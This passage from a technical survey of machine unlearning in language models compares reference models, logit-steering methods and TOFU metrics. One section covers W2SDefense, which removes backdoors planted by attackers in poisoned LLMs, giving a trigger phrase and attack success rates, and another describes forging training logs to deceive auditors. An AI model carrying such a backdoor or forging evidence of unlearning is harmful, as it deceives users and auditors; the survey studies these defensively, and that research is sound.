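A checkpoint saved before the model learned the forget data produces outputs that those data did not influence. It can replace the random network in the two-teacher loss of Chundawat and colleagues, so that the student imitates the checkpoint on forget prompts and the original model on retain prompts. Savelli and colleagues tried a checkpoint of this kind, the base model, as a teacher, but training in that run damaged the model so much that we can learn little about the target from the result.

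An earlier checkpoint provides a clean target only if it was saved before the model trained on any of the forget data. Llama 2 7B is a clean checkpoint for MUSE-News because its training ended before the articles appeared. The famous people in RWKU have no such checkpoint, since text about them appeared throughout the model's original training. Even with a clean checkpoint, the targets for retain prompts come from the original model and may still reflect the forget data. Someone also has to sort the prompts into forget and retain groups.

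An early checkpoint also lacks everything else the model learned later. Suppose a company fine-tunes a support model on customer records in March and on a new price list in May. In July a customer asks the company to delete her records. A natural forget prompt is "Which plan is she on, and what does it cost?" A retained-only model couldn't identify her plan but could give the May prices. The February checkpoint was trained on neither the records nor the new prices, so training toward its answer teaches the student to quote old prices whenever her name comes up. The student loses useful knowledge, and the old prices are a sign that something happened to her records.

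The same goes for response style. A TOFU model trained only on the retained data has learned from thousands of answers about other invented authors, so it answers questions about a missing author in the same confident style. The chat model from before that fine-tuning was never trained on this format and may well say that it has no information about the person. If it does, the student will learn to say the same about the forgotten authors while answering confidently about all the others.

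A developer who has kept both the checkpoint and the later training data can do better by resuming training from the checkpoint without the forget data. This produces a retained-only model and takes only as much compute as the later part of the training. The earlier checkpoint is useful as a target mainly when that part was long or its data are no longer available.

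## Smaller models and models from other families as the reference

A developer who cannot afford to retrain a large model without the forget data may still be able to afford a small one. Training a model with a fortieth of the parameters on the same text takes about a fortieth of the compute. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) built TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion parameters, to keep Llama 3.1 70B from reproducing copyrighted books. They trained it on 169.5 billion tokens of openly licensed text.

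If none of TinyComma's training text came from the forget set, it qualifies as a safe reference in Georgiev and colleagues' sense. But small clean models write less well. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a model trained on copyrighted text was given the first line of *The Fellowship of the Ring* and continued the novel word for word, while a clean model produced a repetitive, less fluent passage.

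### What goes wrong when a large model copies a small one

Suppose a developer trains the large model to reproduce the small clean model's logits on forget prompts. Write $L$ for the original large model's logit for some answer, $L^{*}$ for the logit that a large retained-only model would give, and $s_{\text{clean}}$ for the small clean model's. The change that the training asks for is

$$s_{\text{clean}}-L=(L^{*}-L)+(s_{\text{clean}}-L^{*})$$

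The term $L^{*}-L$ is the effect of removing the forget data, which is what the developer wants. The term $s_{\text{clean}}-L^{*}$ is the gap between a small model and a large one when neither has seen the forget data. Copying the small model applies both, so the student also picks up the small model's errors.

In an invented example, the forget set includes the fact that an author who grew up in Lisbon wrote her first novel in French. The prompt mentions Lisbon and asks which language she wrote it in. A large model that was never trained on text about her would probably answer Portuguese, but the small models in this example wrongly associate Lisbon with Spanish.

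| Answer | Large original | Small original | Small clean | Target from copying | Target from adding the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French (true) | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 + (1 − 4) = 3 |
| Portuguese | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 + (1 − 1) = 3 |
| Spanish | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 + (2 − 2) = 0 |

Copying the reference model's outputs makes the student forget the author, lowering the probability of "French" from 95% to 21%. But the student also learns a mistake about Portugal, and the probability of "Spanish" rises from less than 1% to 58%.

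He and colleagues leave the large model's weights unchanged and mix its probabilities with the small model's for every token. They keep the mixture as close to the large model as possible while limiting its total KL divergence from the small model over the whole text. Tokens on which the models agree add almost nothing to this total, leaving more of the limit for later tokens. If the large model is certain of the next word of a novel and the small one gives that word a probability of 1%, following the large model adds ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, so a long verbatim passage soon reaches the limit.

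Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the large model and the clean one. With TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B, it added only about 10% overhead to generation. But the budget still can't separate memorised text from ability. If the small model gives a word a probability of 1% because it lacks ordinary knowledge, that word uses the same 4.6 nats of the budget as a memorised one.

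### Adding the difference between two small models

The last column of the table uses a second small model, one that did learn the forget data. The target becomes

$$\ell_{\text{target}}=\ell_{\text{large}}+\alpha\,\big(\ell_{\text{small, clean}}-\ell_{\text{small, original}}\big)$$

where ℓ stands for a model's logits and α sets the strength of the correction. Both small models prefer Spanish to Portuguese by the same amount, so their shared mistake cancels. With α = 1, "French" and "Portuguese" each get 49% and "Spanish" gets 2%.

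That may still be too much for "French". *UCD* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson, 2025) gives a condition under which the formula recovers the retained-only model exactly. The forget data must have changed the large model's log-probabilities by the same multiple of the small model's change for every token. If a large retained-only model would give "French" a logit of 1.5, the forget data raised that logit by 4.5 in the large model but by only 3 in the small one, so α should be 1.5. With that setting, "French" falls to 18% and "Portuguese" rises to 79%.

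Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that exact proportionality is unlikely in practice. It fails, for example, when the large model memorised a passage and the small one did not. The difference between the two small models' outputs on that passage is then close to zero, so no reasonable value of α removes the passage from the large model's output.

The data for the small models matter too. For UCD, Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B on the forget set and another on the retain set, then used the pair to steer Llama 2 13B. On MUSE-News, the result came very close to retraining:

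| Model | Verbatim recall of forget text | Forget questions | Retained questions | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained-only | 21.0 | 38.1 | 46.2 | 0 |
| UCD | 20.5 | 36.4 | 43.9 | 9.6 |
| Negative preference optimisation with a retain loss | 1.0 | 28.8 | 34.3 | 64.6 |

This choice of data doesn't quite fit their own proposition, because the large model was trained on both sets, while the small model that stands in for it was trained only on the forget set. Only the copy trained on the retain set can answer a question about retained data, so the formula makes that answer more likely, although it needs no correction. This may partly explain why a Llama 2 70B model, steered by a 13B pair, scored about 62% on TOFU's utility measure, compared with about 45% for the retrained model. Suriyakumar and colleagues instead credit this style of decoding with improving text in general. Users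 may welcome the higher score, but it still departs from the reference.

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, used the same formula but chose the small models' training data more carefully for TOFU. TOFU's retain set is nine times the size of its forget set, so two models trained on one set each would differ partly because one had more fine-tuning. They therefore used one small model trained on both sets and another trained on the retain set alone. Both were versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and the model to be unlearned was Llama 3.1 8B. For MUSE-News, they trained one small model on each set, as in UCD.

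Merchant and Levy's TOFU results fit the idea that small models understate the change. The retained-only model had a privacy score of 0.98 on the benchmark. Divergence Decoding scored 0.53 with α = 1, 0.95 with α = 1.5, and 0.73 with α = 2, where the correction overshot. With 3-billion-parameter helpers, the best α was only 1.2, presumably because larger helpers absorb more of the forget data, so the difference between them needs less amplification. They could choose α this way because they had a retained-only model to compare with. A developer without one would have to guess, or perhaps calibrate α on smaller models that are practical to retrain.

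They also tried replacing the helpers with trigram models, which predict each token from counts of short token sequences. These did surprisingly well on some MUSE questions that closely resembled the training text. They failed almost entirely on TOFU, because a helper can only remove what it has learned, and a trigram model can't learn much about an author.

### Offset unlearning and ULD

Two earlier methods also steer a large model with the logits of smaller ones, but neither uses a small clean model.

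Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, start with two identical copies of Llama 2 7B and add their difference to the logits of Llama 2 13B. At first the difference is zero. One copy stays fixed, and training changes the other until the combined output forgets:

$$\ell_{\text{combined}}=\ell_{\text{large}}+\alpha\,\big(\ell_{\text{small, tuned}}-\ell_{\text{small, fixed}}\big)$$

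The formula looks the same as before, but the tuned copy is not a reference. It is trained with an ordinary unlearning loss, such as gradient ascent, applied to the combined output. Gradient ascent has no stopping point of its own, so Huang and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the word overlap with the true answers on TOFU's forget set matched a retrained model's.

With gradient ascent, the method closely matched retraining on the forget set. The overlap was 38.6, against 38.9 for retraining, and the average probability of the true answer was 15.2% for both. But the method also destroyed much of what the model should have kept. Overlap on the retained authors fell from 96.3 to 41.0, while retraining left it at 95.8. Applying gradient ascent directly to the large model left this overlap at 51.2, but did more damage to answers about real authors.

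The fictional author Hina Ameen writes about geology. The combined model still answered "geology" with α = 0.2, fluently answered "mythology" with α = 1, and produced gibberish with α = 5.

Unlearning from Logit Difference, or ULD, needs only one helper. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, train it to do the opposite of unlearning, so that it remembers the forget set and has no preference among tokens on retained text. They then subtract its logits:

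$$\ell_{\text{unlearned}}=\ell_{\text{large}}-\alpha\,\ell_{\text{helper}}$$

On a retained prompt, the helper should give every token the same logit, so subtracting its logits doesn't change any probabilities. On a forget prompt, the helper assigns a high probability to the true answer, so the subtraction lowers that answer's probability. The helper consists of the first 8 of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers plus its output layer, with about 20 million added parameters. Ji and colleagues train only the added parameters, so this method takes the least compute to set up.

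But the helper learns every word of the forget text, including ordinary words that a retained-only model would also predict. With a pair of small models, those words cancel because the clean model predicts them too. ULD has to handle them through its training data, so Ji and colleagues add copies of the forget text with wrong facts and train the helper to have no preference on those copies. This presumably leaves it confident only about the true facts. Word overlap on the forget set was 12.7 without the copies and 42.4 with them, compared with 39.8 for the retained-only model. Paraphrases of the true text were just as important. Without them, a statistical test easily distinguished the unlearned model's answers from a retained-only model's.

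On TOFU with 10% of the authors forgotten, the full method passed that test and kept the original model's utility score of 0.62. Overlap on the retained authors fell from 98.2 to 85.9, so the claim that ULD loses nothing holds for utility but not for overlap. Without a reference, the model can also output false claims in place of what it forgot. Late in training on a document about Isaac Newton, the combined model's output described Newton as a fictional character who never existed.

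Merchant and Levy ran all these approaches on Llama 3.1 8B. The overall score in their results below is the harmonic mean of the other three scores, so one low score pulls it down sharply.

| Method | What the small models learn | Overall | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none used | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Retained-only model | none used | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
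| Divergence Decoding, α = 1.5 | one learns both sets, the other only the retain set | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Offset unlearning | one stays fixed, the other learns a correction | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| ULD | one learns the forget set and no preference elsewhere | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Negative preference optimisation | none used | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Offset unlearning's low utility is consistent with the damage in Huang and colleagues' own table, and Ji and colleagues also got poor results with it. ULD's score is harder to explain because it is far below the one Ji and colleagues reported. The two groups used different models, and ULD is evidently sensitive to how researchers prepare the paraphrases and wrong facts. I would not treat either score as ULD's true performance.

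A variant of Divergence Decoding suppresses the 20 tokens on which the small models disagree most, regardless of how much they disagree. It scored 0.85 overall, higher than the retained-only model. Its forgetting score was 0.80, against 0.53 for the retained-only model, and its privacy score was 0.81, against 0.98. Its overall score was higher because it forgot more than the retained-only model, which makes it a worse match to that model.

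### From steering to a changed model

Offset unlearning, ULD, UCD and Divergence Decoding all adjust the large model's outputs during generation and leave its weights unchanged. Anyone who has those weights can recover the original model by running it without the helper models. ULD, UCD and Divergence Decoding also keep a small model that has learned the forget set, which seems inconsistent with a deletion request. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against presenting UCD as permanent deletion.

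Huang and colleagues also point out two practical advantages. A developer can steer a model without access to its weights, as long as its provider reveals the logits, and can use different small models for different requests.

Merchant and Levy change the large model's weights by training it on the forget set to reproduce the combined output, using the reverse KL divergence. The pair of small models is now a reference in the full sense, because its outputs are training targets. The resulting model scored 0.73 overall on TOFU, with 0.51 for forgetting, 0.89 for privacy and 0.95 for utility. Its overall score was somewhat below that of steering but above those of the other weight-changing methods they tested. The model also matched the retained-only model when they sampled many answers to the same question to check whether any revealed the fact.

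Distillation takes compute at the start, while steering adds some to every answer. Two 1-billion-parameter helpers add about 25% to the compute of an 8-billion-parameter model. By Merchant and Levy's formula, with ten epochs of distillation, steering has used more compute in total once the model has processed about 130 times as many tokens as the forget set contains. If the forget set is a few hundred questions and answers, a busy service would pass that point very quickly.

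### A small teacher that removes a backdoor

Work on backdoors offers a test of a large model copying a small clean one directly. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model, which then gives the attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a trigger. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, call their defence W2SDefense. They fine-tune BERT, a small language model from 2018, on clean data for a classification task. They then train a much larger poisoned model on the same data with three losses, which reward it for

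- giving the correct labels,
- matching BERT's output probabilities, and
- matching BERT's final internal features, after an extra layer brings them to the same size.

When LLaMA3 classified film reviews as positive or negative and the trigger was a rare string of letters, the attack succeeded 99.78% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.20% of the time with W2SDefense. Accuracy on normal reviews barely changed, from 96.05% to 95.83%.

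This looks like strong support for a small clean teacher, but the credit does not go to matching its outputs. Zhao and colleagues tested the losses separately, using the trigger phrase "I watched this 3D movie":

| Training losses | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 99.89% | 90.21% | 83.06% |
| Labels and outputs | 84.27% | 91.20% | 68.54% |
| Labels and features | 5.39% | 5.83% | 32.56% |
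| All three | 9.13% | 10.89% | 10.89% |

The figures are the attack's success rates. Matching outputs left the backdoor mostly working, while matching features removed most of it. Matching outputs probably did so little because the training data contained no triggers. On clean reviews the poisoned model already gave nearly the same answers as the teacher, so the output loss had little to correct. Oracle matching had a similar problem in the linear model when its training mixture left out the forget examples.

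The experiment is weaker evidence on whether a large model inherits a small one's errors. The true labels counteract BERT's mistakes during training, but forget prompts have no such labels. A model choosing between two labels also has far less ability to lose than one producing open-ended writing.

### Different vocabularies

BERT and LLaMA3 come from different families, but in that task they had the same set of possible labels. When language models generate text, each predicts tokens from its own vocabulary. One model might split "unlearning" into "un" and "learning" and another into "unlearn" and "ing", so their probabilities can't be matched token by token.

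The simplest way around this is to have the reference write answers and fine-tune the student on the text. This works with any pair of models but discards the probabilities of answers that the reference did not write. Another way is to compare the probabilities that the two models give to whole words or longer stretches of text that end at the same character. If the reference gives "un" a probability of 0.5 and then "learning" 0.4, it gives the word 0.20 through those two tokens. A student that gives "unlearn" 0.8 and then "ing" 0.25 also gives the word 0.20, so the two agree exactly although they share no token.

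He and colleagues compare models by bytes, the units in which computers store text. They use each model's token probabilities to calculate the probability of every possible next byte, counting all the tokens that could begin with it. Any two models then have the same 256 options, but there are about four times as many steps because English text takes about four bytes per token. For TinyComma, they also avoided mismatched tokenizers by training it with Llama 3.1's tokenizer, which is only possible when training the reference from scratch.

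Merchant and Levy use a table that links tokens by their spelling. The table links a helper's token "abcd" to "abcd" in the large model's vocabulary and to longer tokens such as "abcde". The helpers' logit difference for "abcd" then applies to all of them. This is quick, but it treats tokens as equivalent when they only start with the same letters.

They used this table to run one of the few direct tests of unlearning with models from another family. They fine-tuned pairs of OLMo 2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 1.7B and used each pair to steer Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU.

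| Helpers | Overall | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

These rows all use the linear formula. The variant that suppresses a fixed number of tokens scored between 0.44 and 0.59. On TOFU, the other families scored well below the same-family result, although Merchant and Levy describe them as close to it. Plain gradient ascent on the large model scored 0.63. The vocabulary may not be the only cause of the drop, since the helpers also differ in their original training and may have learned the invented authors differently.

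### Different habits

The test above uses two models from the other family, so any tendencies they share should mostly cancel. Copying a single model from another family would not cancel its tendencies. The following is inference, because neither Merchant and Levy nor Zhao and colleagues tested it.

Chat models differ in answer length, formatting and when they refuse. A student that copies a model from another family would pick up that model's habits on forget prompts only. A checkpoint from before fine-tuning can cause the same mismatch. An observer might also recognise the change in style.

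Even a pair of small models may not cancel every difference unrelated to the forget data. If the model that learned the forget data answers a question and the clean one refuses, their difference contains both the missing fact and the tendency to refuse, and the formula would pass both on to the large model. Fine-tuning both small models on the same style of answer, as Merchant and Levy's TOFU setup does, should reduce this problem.

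### When the borrowed model has read the forget data

A model trained by someone else may also have seen the forget data. In the Lisbon example, suppose the supposedly clean small model was also trained on text about the author and gives "French" a logit of 4. Copying it gives a target of 4, so "French" remains the most likely answer. Using the difference between the two helper models is even worse. Both have learned the fact, so it cancels out just as a shared mistake would, and the large model's logit stays at 6 + (4 − 4) = 6.

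For recent text such as MUSE-News, dates can show whether a reference model could have seen the forget data. Suriyakumar et al. left out the Harry Potter part of MUSE because they could not get a model that hadn't seen the books, and making one would have meant retraining Llama 2 from scratch. A model from another family is unlikely to help with books that famous. He et al. classify almost all available language models as possibly trained on copyrighted text.

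A model trained only on openly licensed text is a better candidate, but it may still have seen some of the forget data, because openly licensed pages can quote or summarise a novel. The developer would need to search the model's training data to check, which is possible only if its makers have published them.

If no clean small model exists, Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest using a small model that has already gone through another unlearning method. In their tests on TOFU and MUSE-News, this improved forgetting compared with using the other method alone, without reducing utility. It helped only when the other method had worked reasonably well, and made little difference when that method was gradient ascent.

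## Why "the model that never saw the data" is not a single model

The stand-ins described so far all try to approximate the retained-only model, but more than one model fits that name. Removing the forget set from the training data doesn't determine how to train on the rest. Modern language models are trained in several stages, and anyone who retrains one has to choose the order of those stages.

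### Two records, two orders

A linear model with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, that both start at zero can show why training order matters. A retained record has only the first feature and a target of 1, so fitting it requires $w_1=1$. A forget record has both features and a target of 3, so fitting it requires $w_1+w_2=3$. The model trains on one record and then the other, each time moving to the nearest weights that fit the current record exactly.

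If the retained record comes first, the weights move to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). If the forget record comes first, they move to (1.5, 1.5) and then to (1, 1.5). A model trained only on the retained record stops at (1, 0).

A developer now tries to remove the forget record by gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1. Each step multiplies the model's error on that record by 1.4. The table lists each model's values for the retained record, then the forget record.

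| Training order | Before unlearning | After 4 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained, then forget | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Forget, then retained | 1 and 2.5 | 0.29 and 1.08 | −5.98 and −11.46 |
| Retained-only model | 1 and 1 | not applicable | not applicable |

The model that learned the forget record last has zero error on it, so gradient ascent never changes the model. The other model comes close to the right value for the forget record after four steps, but by then its value for the retained record is wrong, and further steps make both values worse.

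Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, prove a general version of this. They call an unlearning algorithm local if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set, as gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation do. Their models are linear, with more weights than data, and train on two datasets in opposite orders. Each stage penalises movement away from the previous stage's weights. If $\Delta_0$ is the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning, then after $t$ steps of gradient ascent it is

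$$\Delta_t=\Big(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^{\top}X_U\Big)^{t}\Delta_0$$

where $X_U$ holds the $k$ forget inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix and η is the step size. The correct answers for the forget inputs drop out because they are the same for both models. Any part of $\Delta_0$ that affects predictions on the forget inputs grows at every step, and such a part exists with probability one. The mean squared gap between the two models' predictions on a large enough test set therefore ends up growing at least as fast as $(1+\rho)^{2t}$ for some positive ρ, which is 0.4 in the example above.

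If both models were within a mean squared distance ε of the same retained-only model, they would be within 4ε of each other. So if they are more than 4ε apart, at most one of them can be within ε of that model.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers gradient ascent on a squared error in linear models, and it guarantees failure only after enough steps. It also assumes that both models take the same number of steps, so it doesn't apply if a developer stops the two runs at different times. In the theorem's setting, gradient ascent moves almost any single model arbitrarily far from a fixed target if it runs long enough, so training order alone doesn't explain the eventual failure. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use retained data, methods that change the original training to make later unlearning easier, and certified procedures that need more access to the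 model or data.

### Language models with different histories

Developers avoid long runs of gradient ascent because such runs tend to ruin the model, so Yu and colleagues also tested whether training order matters within a few unlearning steps. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school maths problems from GSM8K, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set and came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages kept the same order. Every model then went through the same unlearning procedure for one epoch.

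The table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K, in percentage points, after gradient ascent.

| Position of the refusals | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +12.1 | +5.9 | +1.8 |
| Second | +19.3 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Third | +18.7 | −22.5 | −18.1 |
| Last | +36.2 | +0.7 | −55.4 |

Yu and colleagues summarise these results as a loss of accuracy that varies by over 20% with the order of training, but the signs in their table suggest that some models improved at maths, perhaps because they stopped refusing questions. The spread is still large, at 24 points for Llama 2 13B and 57 for the smallest Qwen model. For most of the models, each figure comes from a single run.

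If two models change by different amounts during unlearning, that doesn't prove they end up with different predictions, since one may have started further from the shared endpoint. Two of the Llama models provide stronger evidence. Versions of these models with different histories started with nearly identical predictions on both forget and retain prompts, but still diverged during unlearning.

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and algorithm, forgetting was slowest when the refusals had come last. The linear example suggests part of the reason, since a model that has just learned something fits it well and so gets only a small gradient from it. That can't be the whole explanation if models with the same initial predictions also diverge.

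Order also affected how deeply a model forgot. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught Llama 3.2 3B a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers to each of 40 unsafe requests, using all six possible orders. They then targeted one of the compliant answers for unlearning. The other compliant answer became less likely too, but only in the two orders where the model had learned the targeted answer first. *On the Path Dependence of Gradient Ascent-Based Unlearning* reports that the order of examples within the forget set also changes the balance between forgetting and retention in image classifiers.

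A method that trains toward a reference's outputs is not local, because those outputs contain information about the retained data. In the two-record example, training both models to give the retained-only values of 1 and 1 brings both to the weights (1, 0), regardless of their history.

Someone still has to choose the order in which the reference model trains on the retained data. The four versions of each language model had the same retained-only target because the other three stages always came in the same order. If both records in the linear example were retained, the two orders would produce two different retained-only models, one assigning the pair of features a value of 3 and the other 2.5. Yu and colleagues prove that, in their linear setting, opposite orders give different weights with probability one.

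If the developer kept a record of the original training order, the natural choice is to reuse it with the forget data left out. Even then, if the original model later trained on its own answers, some of those answers probably reflected the forget data. A model trained only on the retained data would have written different ones, so the developer has to decide whether to reuse the old answers or generate new ones.

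### What the retained data still teach

Suppose a novelist asks a company to delete an interview in which she says she was born in Porto. The retain set contains a festival programme that mentions her twin brother's birth in Porto. A model trained only on the retain set might make the connection and give "Porto" a probability of 0.85, compared with 0.95 for the original model. An unlearned model that matched this reference perfectly would still reveal her birthplace. If the developer suppressed "Porto" to 0.05, the divergence from the reference would be 2.13 nats (with the reference first), compared with 0.07 if the developer left the original model unchanged. As these invented numbers illustrate, suppressing an answer can take a model much further from the reference than doing nothing.

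Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how often models can still complete text after being retrained without it. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, gave each model the first 25 tokens of a training document, and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences. They deleted the completed sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences.

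The retain set contained other versions of the same text. Liu and colleagues searched for near-duplicates of a few randomly chosen sequences that had survived, and found some for each. They also tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with a listed sequence. Only about 1% of the sequences survived this filter, and many of those were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

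So a request to remove a passage can lead to very different retained-only models, depending on what counts as a copy. The model can still recite the passage if the definition is narrow, but a broad definition removes a lot of text that has nothing to do with the passage, because unrelated documents often share five tokens in a row.

Searching for overlap can also miss the passage. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with only 0.5 billion parameters on many copies of a text, each with about half of its tokens randomly replaced. The model learned to complete the original word for word, though it had never been trained on an intact copy. They conclude that unlearning alone is not enough to keep certain text out of a model's output.

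### Skills that outlast the examples

A model can also keep too much while appearing to have forgotten everything. Take the developer from the first section who used a competitor's mathematical reasoning without permission, and suppose the models scored as follows:

| Model | Problems in the forget set | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 70% |
| Retained-only | 45% | 45% |
| Trained to refuse the forget problems | 0% | 69% |

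The refusing model does not match the retained-only model in either column. It solves none of the forget problems, although a model that never saw them would solve nearly half. On new problems, it keeps almost all of the 25 points that the competitor's data added.

Yoon and colleagues call a skill or habit a "derived capability" if a model gained it from the forget data and can apply it beyond those examples. They argue that a model equivalent to a retrained one must lose such a capability to the extent that the retrained model lacks it, even if users would miss the capability.

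Poisoned data are a real case, because an attacker chooses the examples for their effect on other inputs. Yoon and colleagues cite tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which every example in the forget set was poisoned. Existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour the poison had caused, across several kinds of attack and model.

The maths case also shows that "never saw the data" can mean two things. Retraining on $D\setminus F$ removes the competitor's data without replacing it. A developer who had never had those data would probably have bought or written other maths problems, and the resulting model might also have scored 70%. Yoon and colleagues choose the model retrained on $D\setminus F$, which is easier to define because nobody has to guess what the developer would have used instead.

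### Can retraining prove that a model has forgotten?

As mentioned in the first section, Thudi and colleagues proved that different data can lead to nearly the same weights. Their proof relies on how training uses batches. Each step follows the average gradient of a small batch of examples. Suppose a batch contains a forget example with a gradient of 4 for some weight and a retained example with a gradient of 0. The average is 2, so two other retained examples with gradients of 1 and 3 would have produced the same step.

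Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, call this kind of substitution forging. A dishonest developer edits the training log, replacing every batch that contained the forget example with a batch of retained examples that gives nearly the same step. The new log omits the forget example but still leads to the model that the developer already has. An auditor who recomputes the steps will accept the log, because the check has to allow for small numerical differences between computers. The developer can then claim to have retrained the model when none of its weights have changed. Thudi and colleagues show that this works for standard models and datasets.

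Defining unlearning by whole distributions of models may not solve this problem. Ordinary retraining picks its batches at random and would almost never pick this sequence, but Thudi and colleagues describe a way of sampling retained batches that would also reproduce the original distribution of models.

But that sampling rule needs information from the forget set to imitate the steps the forget example caused. Even though no forget example appears in its batches, it fails Georgiev and colleagues' requirement that a safe reference not depend on the forget set. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that, for text, a definition based on the dataset's contents misses whatever else the training procedure had access to.

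This fixes the definition, but it doesn't help an auditor who has only the finished model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can prove only that it ran a particular algorithm, and suggest verifiable computation, which produces evidence that a program ran as claimed. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All* (2025) attributes forgeability to evaluating unlearning with scores and calls for a formal definition based on indistinguishability.

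### Which retrained model?

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* that a model may have lost all trace of the forget data and still differ from the particular retrained model it is compared with. A model retrained with another learning rate or architecture would also never have seen the forget data, and the unlearned model might match that one. They therefore accept a match with a model produced by any training procedure that uses only the retained data.

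Nobody can test every procedure for retraining without the forget set, but the Interclass Confusion test doesn't need a retrained model. It swaps labels between two classes and makes the mislabelled photographs the forget set. Kurmanji and colleagues tested SCRUB this way. The remaining labels are correct, so a model that still systematically confuses the two classes has kept something from the forget set, whichever retraining procedure it might have been compared with. The test counts mistakes on the swapped photographs to measure what the model memorised, and on unseen photographs to measure what it generalised.

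Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, since the model may have kept other things. The researcher also has to plant the wrong labels before training, so the test can evaluate an unlearning method but not a model already in use.

The test also shows that unlearning sometimes has to improve a model. If half of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong, a network that memorises them will do little better than chance on new examples. A network retrained on only the correct half should do much better. An unlearning method that can only remove things from a model will never match the retrained network's accuracy.

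Another reply to Goel and colleagues is to compare unlearned models with a collection of retrained ones, as KLoM does. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) sets this up as a game in which an adversary tries to tell forgotten examples from unseen ones over many splits of the data. The adversary's advantage is exactly zero for retraining and stays below a known limit for certified methods. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) does not use retrained models. It requires the unlearned model to pass a statistical test of independence and proves that passing this test and meeting a condition on usefulness together imply approximate unlearning in the usual sense.

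A collection of retrained models reflects only the variation that the researcher includes. Suppose models retrained with ten random seeds assign a true answer a probability between 8% and 12%, and changing the order of the training stages widens that range to between 5% and 30%. An unlearned model that assigns the answer 20% fails against the first range but passes against the second. Adding more learning rates and architectures loosens the standard further. Researchers should therefore decide which retraining procedures count before they see the results. Yoon and colleagues ask them to report how they obtained the reference, preferably by retraining with the same settings, and to say what any substitute fails to capture.

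Training toward a reference also requires a single target for each prompt, which is a problem when retrained models disagree. Suppose one retrained model assigns 90% probability to the novelist's father being a teacher and 10% to his being a farmer, while another does the reverse. Their average is 50% for each. The KL divergence between either model and the average is 0.37 nats (taking the retrained model first), compared with 1.76 nats between the two models, so the average is the safer target if the aim is a small expected distance. But a student trained on the average will be less confident than either retrained model. Copying just one of them gives the student a normal level of confidence, but its preference for one answer may come only from that model's random seed.

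## How closeness to the reference is measured, and when the measure misleads

Comparing whole groups of retrained models, as KLoM does, takes too much compute for most work on language models. The TOFU benchmark's forget quality score takes less, because it needs only one unlearned model and one trained only on the retained data. Researchers still use this score, recently in *Multimodal View Training* (2026), so its weaknesses affect much of the published evidence about unlearning.

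### TOFU's forget quality

The calculation starts with one number for each forget question. For example, a question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro, an invented author, mostly writes in, and the answer in the training data is historical fiction. A model may give the training sentence a high probability only because it memorised the wording. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, therefore use a paraphrase of the true answer and five false versions of that paraphrase, such as one that says "Romance". For a question $q$, a true paraphrase $\tilde a$ and false answers $\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_5$, the truth ratio is

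$$R=\frac{\tfrac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents keep a long answer from looking unlikely just because it is long. To take invented numbers, suppose the true paraphrase gets 0.60 after this adjustment and the false ones average 0.15. The ratio is 0.25, which suggests that the model knows the answer. A model with no idea might give them 0.40 and 0.38, for a ratio of 0.95.

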